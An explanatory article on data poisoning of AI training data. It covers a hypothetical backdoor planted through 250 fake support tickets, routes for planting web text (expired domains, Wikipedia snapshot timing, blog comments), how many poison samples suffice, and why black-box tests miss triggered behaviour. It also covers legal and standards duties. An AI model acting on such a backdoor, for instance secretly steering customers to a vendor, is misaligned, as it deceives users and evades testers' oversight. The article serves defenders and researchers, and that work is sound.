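# Data poisoning of AI training sets, and why testing a deployed model can miss it

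## How models are trained and how finished models are tested

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, alters or removes an artificial intelligence model's training text so that the finished model behaves in a way the attacker has chosen. The attacker often needs no access to the developer's computers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, give attackers many opportunities because developers train them on trillions of words written by strangers. Testing mostly happens after training, when a tester sends the running model questions and judges its answers. How much poisoning such a test can catch depends on what training does to a document and on how much of the model and its history the tester can see.

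### From web pages to a released model

A developer starts by collecting text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest public accounts of the process in *Olmo 3*. They released a family of language models together with the training data and code. They began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, which held 252.6 billion documents. Commercial developers draw on similar sources and publish less about them. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the sources for its model Claude Opus 5 include Common Crawl, datasets from the code-hosting site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, private datasets from unnamed third parties, and pages that Anthropic's own crawler fetched between March 2024 and July 2026. Anyone who runs a website, edits Wikipedia or uploads code to GitHub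 can add text to a collection like this. GitHub code made up about 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

Filtering then removes most of the crawl. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies reduced the total to 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents. A classifier then scored each remaining page for quality, and the best pages could appear in the training text up to seven times. Another pipeline, described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), adds a classifier for sensitive content and a filter that removes advertisements and navigation bars line by line. Such filters mostly assess a page's form, so a fluent page with one planted falsehood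 looks much like a good page.

Outsiders indirectly influence the filters, although they do not edit the data during filtering. The examples of good text used to train the Olmo 3 quality classifier came partly from public collections of forum answers and chatbot conversations. The JoyAI developers built two of their filters by adapting Qwen, a family of models from another company.

Pretraining is the long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across the whole collection. For Olmo 3 this meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Once the run begins, outsiders can't add to the chosen text, but the model learns from anything of theirs that is already in it. Ettinger and colleagues followed the main run with a shorter one on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Questions and answers generated from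 Reddit posts made up 5.9% of that text, so forum users could influence this stage too.

A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers shape its behaviour by fine-tuning it on much smaller datasets. They usually begin with example conversations for the model to imitate. They may then show it pairs of replies with one marked as better, and reward it for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, was trained on 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, then fine-tuned on 939,000 example conversations, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 samples for the reward stage. One false example is therefore a far larger share of a fine-tuning set than one false page is of the web crawl.

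Fewer outsiders can reach fine-tuning data than web data, but those who can have more direct access to it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company hires workers through outside platforms for tasks such as choosing between replies. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, and that an attacker could become one. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

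New training data also comes in after a model is released. Developers offer the finished model through a website or a programming interface, or publish it for anyone to download. Some of the chats users then have with it can become training data. Anthropic, for example, may train on a chat if the user has pressed a feedback button or otherwise agreed. Businesses also fine-tune released models on their own records, which contain whatever their customers, staff and suppliers have put into them.

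### A support assistant with 250 planted tickets

Suppose a company that sells network equipment downloads a released model and fine-tunes it on 100,000 old support tickets, each with a customer's question and the staff's reply. A contractor who cleaned up the tickets has slipped in 250 fake ones. Each fake ticket mentions the product code KR-408 and has a polite, accurate reply that ends by recommending one particular vendor for spare parts. After fine-tuning, the model handles questions about refunds, passwords and broken routers as the company hoped, but when a customer mentions KR-408, it recommends that vendor.

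The 250 tickets are poison samples, and the behaviour the model learns from them is a backdoor, meaning it appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The code KR-408 is the trigger, and the recommendation is the payload, which is what the model does when the trigger is present. Triggers can also be topics, writing styles or dates, and payloads vary as widely. For example, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

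Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If someone who knows the trigger sends the assistant 200 questions containing KR-408 and 184 replies recommend the vendor, the rate is 92%. Souly and colleagues also measure how well a backdoor hides, using the share of ordinary inputs on which the model behaves normally and the same share for inputs containing something close to the trigger, such as KR-407. An attacker wants all three rates to be high, since an assistant that recommended the vendor to everyone would soon attract complaints.

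A rate of 92% means little without the rate for a clean model, one trained in the same way but without the poison samples. The vendor may be a sensible choice for KR-408 parts, so a clean model might sometimes recommend it too. If an assistant fine-tuned on the other 99,750 tickets recommends the vendor in 4 of the same 200 replies, or 2%, the planted tickets account for the remaining 90 percentage points.

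Researchers can build a clean model because they planted the poison and know what to leave out, but the company in the example does not. If the poison went in during pretraining, building a clean model can also be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 processors to produce their 32-billion-parameter model, and they put the cost at $2.75 million.

The figures in the example are invented. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on as many as 100,000 clean examples, but their well-known result about 250 documents concerns pretraining and doesn't establish how many poisoned support tickets an attack would need.

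### What training leaves behind

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers, billions of them, that together determine how it turns an input into a reply. Training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and works out for every weight whether raising it or lowering it would have reduced the error. In its simplest form the adjustment is:

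new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases. After making the adjustment, the software moves on to the next batch, and the weights contain no record of the slope or of which examples produced it.

With the fine-tuning settings Souly and colleagues used (batches of 32 examples and a single pass over the data), the support assistant's 100,000 tickets produce 3,125 adjustments. At most 250 of these involve a planted ticket, and nearly all of those also average in about 31 honest tickets. The resulting numbers differ slightly from those a clean run would have given. They contain no line that reads "if KR-408, recommend this vendor", and no list of sources to check them against.

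Some training text can be recovered from a finished model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* describes an attempt to extract fine-tuning examples from OLMo 2. The researchers gave the model only the opening markers of a conversation, let it continue, and measured how similar its output was to the real fine-tuning set. They could make this comparison because the OLMo 2 developers had published the set. When a model repeats something it learned, the output doesn't identify the source document. Ettinger and colleagues make the related point that people can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to training data because its whole training history is open. The public has no such history for most deployed models, so testers have to work from the model's behavior.

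### Probes, and activation probes

Testers usually check a finished model with a probe, which is a test prompt or set of prompts, and score the replies with a detector. The detector can be a search for certain words or a second language model acting as judge. Souly and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to classify replies as complying with a harmful request or refusing it. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is a free tool with more than 190 probes, each paired with detectors for the failure it is meant to provoke. By default, it collects five replies to each prompt and reports how many failed. A run can include up to thousands of prompts (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024, *garak*). A result of 840/840 means all 840 replies seemed acceptable, but at five replies per prompt, they came from only 168 different prompts.

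A probe can expose the support assistant's backdoor only if at least one prompt contains KR-408 and the detector counts a polite recommendation of a real vendor as a failure. A detector built to catch slurs or malicious code would pass that reply even if the prompt had triggered the backdoor.

Despite the similar name, an activation probe is a different tool. It is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes text, and uses them to estimate something, such as whether the conversation concerns a dangerous subject. To build one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations and trains the classifier to tell the labels apart. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used the method to find out what information a model holds and where, and have since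 turned it into a safety monitor. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the method takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Unlike a set of prompts, which a tester can send to any number of models, an activation probe works only on the model whose activations it learned from, and using it requires access to the model's internals that most outside testers do not have.

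### How much a tester can see

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Ordinary customers have this level of access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict outside evaluators to it too. Testing time is also short. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

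Some interfaces also return token probabilities. A model computes a probability for every possible next token before picking one, but the text of a reply shows only the token it picked. Suppose the support assistant, when asked about some other product, would name the favoured vendor once in a thousand replies. A tester would need thousands of replies to measure that rate from text alone, but could estimate it from far fewer using the probabilities. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access, a middle level that also includes permission to fine-tune the model on the tester's own data and a limited view of its activations. Developers have a reason to withhold the probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

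White-box access lets the tester read the model's weights, activations and gradients, which are the slopes that training uses to adjust the weights. This makes activation probes possible. For the support assistant, the tester could read every weight that fine-tuning had changed, but could not see the tickets used for fine-tuning.

Writers disagree on whether white-box access includes the training data. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that auditors with white-box access typically do not get the data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This distinction is useful for poisoning because an auditor who has the weights but not the data can examine the effect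 of the planted tickets but not the tickets themselves.

Evaluators can also have different levels of access to training data. Charnock and colleagues, who focus on dangerous capabilities rather than poisoning, describe a minimal level at which the developer names the topics and websites it excluded, and a fuller one at which it reveals what proportion of the data touches on hazardous subjects. Neither level would reveal the 250 planted tickets. Only at the most comprehensive level can an evaluator run controlled searches of the data, and a search for KR-408 would return the planted tickets along with the genuine ones that mention the same product.

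Training records show where each batch of data came from, who handled it, and which saved versions of the model came before and after it. In the example, they might show that one contractor handled all 250 tickets. The company could then fine-tune the original model again without that contractor's tickets and see whether the recommendation disappeared.

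## What counts as data poisoning in research, standards and law

The contractor who added 250 fake tickets to the network company's records poisoned the data by anyone's definition. It is harder to classify a false document whose author may have made a mistake, or wanted to fool human readers, without thinking of the model. Researchers, security agencies and legislators define data poisoning differently, and their definitions affect which incidents a rule covers and where an investigator looks for evidence.

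Three conditions separate data poisoning from other problems with training data. Someone must intend the model to behave in a way that the people responsible for it have not agreed to. That person must add, change or remove training data. And the model's behaviour must change because it learned from the altered data. The first condition mentions agreement because every developer chooses data to shape a model's behaviour. If the network company's managers had written the 250 tickets themselves, they would have been fine-tuning their assistant, even if customers disliked the result.

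Official definitions overlap with this one but don't match it exactly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an adversary's control of part of the training data through "inserting or modifying training samples". That wording leaves out removing samples. A contractor could delete the genuine tickets in which staff recommended a rival vendor, and the assistant might learn much the same preference without any fake tickets to find.

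Poisoned data doesn't have to be obviously wrong, either. Much of the early research concerned classifiers, which learn from examples with labels such as "spam" or "not spam", and the simplest attack was to change the labels. Vassilev and colleagues also describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. For instance, someone might submit specially built files to a service that collects suspected malware and let antivirus programs label them. This can poison the collection even if every label is correct.

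### Cases at the boundary

Honest mistakes don't meet the condition of intent. But if an employee pastes the wrong vendor's name into 250 tickets, the assistant may learn the same bad recommendation as it would from the contractor's fakes, and a tester who sees only its replies can't tell which happened. Security guidance therefore often treats errors and attacks together. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, covers accidental errors and duplicate records alongside malicious changes. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a well-known list of security risks from an open community of software specialists, is even looser, and includes the example of users who unknowingly type confidential information into a chatbot, which may later repeat it. That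 example is better described as a privacy leak, because nobody is trying to change the model.

Propaganda is harder to classify because the answer depends on the author's intent. False articles written to influence voters are not poisoning just because a crawler later copies them into a training set, since the effect on the model is a by-product. The same text would be poisoning if the author published it across hundreds of pages that hardly anyone visits, hoping that crawlers would collect them. The NSA and its partners include disinformation in their account of poisoning, but they define it as the intentional insertion of misleading information into training datasets, which excludes propaganda written only for people. A developer who finds the pages usually can't tell what the author intended and has the same reason to remove them in either case.

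Some artists alter their own pictures to deter companies from training on them. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, changes an image in ways that people hardly notice. A model trained on enough of these images learns a false association and may, for example, draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. This is data poisoning because the artist deliberately alters material that a company may use for training and relies on the model to learn from it. The case fits well under *Erode Dataset Integrity*, an entry in ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American nonprofit research organisation MITRE. The entry describes people who manipulate part of a dataset to make it less useful and less trusted, and to make its users waste resources correcting errors.

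Artists can reply that they changed only their own work and harmed only companies that took it without asking. That is a serious argument about whether they did anything wrong, but it doesn't change the effect on the model. Blocking a company's crawler is different because it keeps the picture out of the training set, and the model learns nothing false from the picture's absence.

A developer's own employee can also poison data, and may find it easier than an outsider because the job comes with permission to edit the files. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they acquire it. The word "poisoning" does not fit well if senior managers order the change, because the people responsible for the model have agreed to it. The technique is the same and users may be the victims, but the developer has built a product that deceives its customers.

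Text that a model looks up while it is running causes the most confusion. Many assistants search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and paste them into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose someone plants a page in the network company's help library that praises the favoured vendor. The assistant may repeat the praise, but its weights don't change, and the behaviour stops when the company deletes the page. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection. OWASP's definition of poisoning, by contrast, includes manipulating "embedding data", meaning text converted into numbers so that software can search it. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, likewise includes data that a model "learns from or retrieves".

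One practical reason for the broader usage is that the same careless permissions may let an intruder write to both the help library and the training set. One web page can also cause both problems, if an assistant retrieves it this month and a crawler collects it for next year's training run. But the two problems need different repairs, because deleting a planted page does not fix a model that has already learned from it.

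### Four effects, and whether ordinary testing could reveal them

The oldest poisoning attacks were meant to make a system worse overall. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known example dates from 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to software that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 another group attacked spam filters by sending spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to block genuine messages. Ordinary testing usually catches this kind of attack because overall accuracy falls. But by then the developer has already paid for the training run, so much of the research is on ways to remove the bad data before training.

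Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a malware detector might correctly flag every dangerous file except one. If the attack affects one test question in 10,000 and the model always gets it wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, and two training runs on clean data can easily differ by more than that. A test can reveal the error only if it includes the targeted input and the tester knows the right answer. Some attacks cover a larger group, such as all records that share certain features, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that any defence against these has limits. They call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

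A backdoor adds a trigger, such as the small patch that researchers put on some training images in BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced the idea. They changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice, and the trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Another group used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature on predictive systems that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since someone has to add the patch or wear the sunglasses. This is less true of language models, because users may type the trigger themselves. Customers with a KR-408 will type the code, for example, so the contractor has nothing more to do after the company trains the assistant.

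Ordinary testing could reveal a backdoor if a prompt happens to contain the trigger, but the cause of the model's behavior may still be unclear. Vassilev and colleagues report that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A model that answers differently when a prompt contains KR-408 may have learned to do so from planted tickets, or the product may really need unusual parts.

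The distinction between targeted errors and backdoors is also less clear in language models. Vassilev and colleagues' example of a targeted attack on generative AI is a model that gives bad answers to any query containing a particular trigger word. Most researchers would call this a backdoor. MITRE avoids the problem in *Poison AI Model* by describing the affected topics, concepts or facts without mentioning triggers.

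Poison can also shift a model's beliefs or preferences without any trigger. Vectra AI cites a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, which made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Ordinary questions about the subject can expose such a shift. A tester can check medical answers against an established reference, but many preferences have no such reference. Suppose the contractor had edited tickets about every product, so that the assistant recommended the favoured vendor in 25% of replies about spare parts instead of 20%. No single reply would look wrong. A tester who had a clean model for comparison would need about 1,100 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Without a clean model, the tester would have no reason to think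 that 25% was too high.

### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Several other attacks can make a model misbehave, and some produce replies that look just like a poisoned model's. They differ in what the attacker changes and in where an investigator would find the evidence.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training material | After the model has learned from it | The training data and the weights |
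| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads while in use | In the conversation where the model reads it | Prompts, retrieved documents and logs |
| Adversarial input | An image, file or passage that someone submits to the finished model | When the model processes that input | The input itself |
| Direct editing of weights | The numbers in the model file | As soon as someone runs the edited model | A comparison with the original file |
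| Malware in a model file | Program code stored with the weights | When a computer loads the file | A scan of the file |

Adversarial inputs exploit weaknesses that a model can have even when its training data is clean. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of small changes to a stop sign that make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. A backdoor trigger can look much the same, because it is also an odd detail in the input that produces the wrong answer. The best way to tell them apart is to try the same detail on a model trained on clean data. That model may well misread the altered stop sign, but it should not respond to a backdoor trigger that it never saw in training.

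Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a word or phrase during training that later works as a universal jailbreak. A tester who found that word or phrase might record it as an ordinary weakness to prompting and never examine the training data.

Editing the weights directly can produce the same behaviour as data poisoning without leaving any poison samples to find. Writers often call this model poisoning, but the term has several meanings. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. MITRE's "Poison AI Model" covers both direct changes to the weights and training on poisoned data, so it overlaps with data poisoning. The EU's AI Act uses "model poisoning" for attacks on the pre-trained components that a developer uses in training. If the network company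 had downloaded a model that already contained a backdoor, this would count as model poisoning under the Act, even if someone had created the backdoor by planting web pages.

Malware in a model file attacks the computer that loads it. Some model file formats can contain program code, and OWASP warns of "malicious pickling", in which harmful code runs when someone loads the file. In May 2026, according to Vectra AI, researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. A malware scanner may detect such code, but it will not detect a learned backdoor, which adds no code to the file.

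### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the main law that mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring or border control, and safety components of some regulated products. The network company's support assistant would almost certainly not be high-risk. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for compliance, which is broadly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

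Paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It also requires, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the training data set or on pre-trained components. Paragraph 4 covers accidents and calls for resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". A company could argue that its own engineer is not a third party, although the sentence about data poisoning doesn't limit who carries out the attacks. Neither sentence of paragraph 5 distinguishes between motives, so a provider would have to consider protest poisoning by artists as well as sabotage by criminals.

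Paragraph 5 requires resilience and lists the kinds of measures that may be necessary to achieve it. It doesn't specify a test, a maximum attack success rate or a minimum level of access for the tester. The measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the provider is the first to judge whether they are. The Act is more specific about accuracy. The instructions for use must state a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but providers have no comparable figure to declare for poisoning. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

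Article 10 governs the data itself, though it doesn't mention attackers. It requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data and to consider where it came from. Training sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". These rules would help against crude poisoning, but the contractor's tickets might well pass a check for errors, since their only fault was a recommendation that seemed plausible.

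The Act's fourth annex requires a provider to keep technical documentation that covers the origin of the training data, the labelling and cleaning methods, the testing procedures and the cybersecurity measures. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into a checklist. Its yes-or-no items include whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and limits, and whether it has completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A company could answer yes to both after sending prompts to a finished model, without examining the training data.

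None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards that would explain how to comply.

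The relevant standard is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are developing it through a joint committee. The summary of its scope in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word and says the standard will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical measures. Those criteria could make Article 15(5) much more concrete. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, the draft came out on 15 May 2026 and the public could comment until 15 July. Readers have to buy the draft to see the proposed criteria, and DIN's version costs €149.80.

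Harmonised standards are voluntary, but according to the Council of the EU, organisations that follow them may presume their systems meet the Act's requirements. A draft gives no such protection. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortened procedure in which the two bodies can skip the formal vote if the public consultation goes well, and will deal with comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore still contain a weakness in the poisoning criteria that an expert pointed out during the consultation.

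Large general-purpose models come under different articles. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats Article 55 as the main counterpart to Article 15 for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. It does not mention data poisoning. Once Article 15(5) applies, a provider that builds a recruitment system on one of these models must still consider model poisoning, but usually cannot inspect the model's training data.

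### What security agencies and voluntary frameworks recommend

The NSA and its partners give the most detailed instructions for protecting data, almost all of which concern process. They recommend that organisations record where data came from in a database that people can add to but not rewrite. They also recommend computing a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and checking it when downloading the data. Anyone who changes the data should sign the change digitally. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should stop the run and audit the data.

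These steps would give an auditor signatures, logs and hash check results to inspect. But they show only that nobody has changed the data since it was hashed. If the contractor's fake tickets were already in the set by then, the hash checks would still pass. Once the company became suspicious, though, the signatures would help it trace the tickets to the contractor.

For models trained by someone else, the agencies advise customers to ask the developer for a formal certificate stating that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer who never checked the data could honestly sign this, because it covers only known problems. The agencies acknowledge that checking is difficult. They call the filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical for now to prescribe precise methods. They say organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled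 datasets should not use them until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

Two of the agencies' other suggestions look weak against backdoors. One is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poison, which they say works if the poison samples are few. In a paper published some months later, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poison samples needed in pretraining stays nearly constant as the clean data grows, so adding more may give little protection. The other suggestion is to monitor performance, because the agencies say slow changes probably reflect drift in the inputs while sudden, dramatic ones suggest an attack. But a backdoored model's performance can remain steady for months and then change only for the customers who happen to use the trigger.

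Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy to give researchers and security staff a common vocabulary, and NIST states that it creates no legal requirement. The taxonomy assigns a code to each attack, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, and discusses defences and their limitations. Vassilev and colleagues write that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. They also warn that poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very hard to detect, and recommend treating models as untrusted components. The network company could follow this advice without finding the poison, for instance by letting the assistant recommend spare parts only from a staff-approved list.

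OWASP warns more directly than the other bodies that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears, which makes it hard to test for. It mostly recommends processes, such as vetting data vendors, tracking dataset versions and keeping a bill of materials, which is an inventory of the data and components in a system. A company could show its inventories and version histories as evidence that it had followed these processes. OWASP also recommends red-team campaigns, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses, and thresholds for flagging anomalous outputs, but it doesn't say how many attacks to try or what result would be good enough.

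The list wrongly includes federated learning as an example of an adversarial technique for testing robustness. Federated learning is a way of training one model across many participants' computers. Vassilev and colleagues identify it as one of the settings where model poisoning is most common, because each participant can send harmful updates.

OWASP released a new edition of its list in August 2026. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison by a security testing company, reports that data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth. Expert votes still count for most of the ranking, but 25% of the weight now comes from records of real incidents, drawn from 7,714 entries in public vulnerability databases. These records probably undercount poisoning, because a successful backdoor is harder to notice than a leaked password or an unexpectedly large bill, and its victims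 may never discover it.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues what attackers do at each step, so that defenders can check their systems against each technique. Its entry *Poison Training Data* covers changes to data or labels and warns that the resulting weaknesses may be hard to detect. Separate entries cover publishing poisoned datasets and attacking through the supply chain. The supply-chain entry *Data* mentions outside labelling services, a close match for the contractor in the ticket example. A copy of the catalogue at PromptRiskDB lists six mitigations for poisoned training data, including a bill of materials. A company could use the entries to show that it had considered each route into its data. Developers of testing tools often label their prompts with OWASP and MITRE codes, but neither organisation's entry on poisoning defines a test that a model could pass.

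## How poison reaches training data, and how much is needed

Text planted on the web affects a released model only if a crawler visits the page, the developer's filters keep the text, the model learns from it during pretraining, and what the model learned lasts through fine-tuning. Researchers have measured each of these steps, but mostly in separate experiments on different models. Following one piece of text from a public website into a commercial chatbot would mean carrying out a real attack.

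### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so. They looked at ten image datasets that are shared as lists of web addresses, without the images. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it.

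For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the trained model mislabel a chosen picture.

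Wikipedia had a different weakness. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which keep any vandalism present when a page is copied. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when a page would be copied to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could have put malicious text in the copies of 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

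Six of the ten image datasets have since added hashes that can be used to detect altered images. Poisoning through Wikipedia also matters less for a large language model than the percentages suggest, because Wikipedia is now a tiny part of the training text, as the Olmo 3 figures showed. Most of the text comes from millions of ordinary websites, which an attacker can't buy or edit one by one.

### Comments on other people's websites

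Many of those websites let visitors write on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the comments under articles and blog posts, which a crawler collects along with the rest of the page. They estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a page from Common Crawl would put poison into a training set:

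chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive text extraction × share of pages that survive filtering

For the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of such pages, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the software that developers use to strip out menus and layout. The planted text was still there in 71.9% of cases. Finally they applied the filters used for Olmo 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and the like kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5% overall. The product is:

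0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random from the crawl. Nearly all of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need to leave only about 6,300 comments. But some sites require an account to comment. In a larger count of pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% accepted comments without one.

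The filters do little to stop a planted comment because they score the whole page, and a few dozen words barely change the score of a long article. Planted comments were not filtered out significantly more often than natural ones, and rewording them over several rounds to get past the filters did not significantly help. Whether a comment gets through seems to depend mostly on the page it is on.

The estimate has some weak points. Graf and colleagues posted only to private copies of blog software, because posting on live sites could have harmed people. A saved page doesn't show whether the site has a spam filter or a moderator, so the estimate may be too high. They also tested only one developer's filters, and other companies may treat comments differently.

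The target of 250 documents also comes from an experiment with much longer texts. Those poison samples averaged 1,680 tokens each, while these comments would average fewer than 40 words. So 190,000 attempts is an estimate for getting 250 poisoned pages into the data, and a working backdoor might need many more.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore remove most crude backdoors but leave most plausible falsehoods.

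Online advertising could let an attacker pay to put text on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. Nearly all the slots were empty because Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose contents never became part of the page's text. The few slots that did contain text held automatic topic links or stray code, not text from advertisers.

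### How many documents are enough

Poison in a training set is mixed with a vast amount of ordinary text. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, and larger models trained on more data would require even more.

Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison samples at random through the data and ran every combination three times. Each sample contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a gibberish payload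 of several hundred random tokens.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. Fluent writing scores low and random tokens score very high. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poison samples, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 samples the attack failed.

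Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor worked about as well in both.

One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. Another may be that the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data, so none of the extra clean text directly contradicts the poison. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

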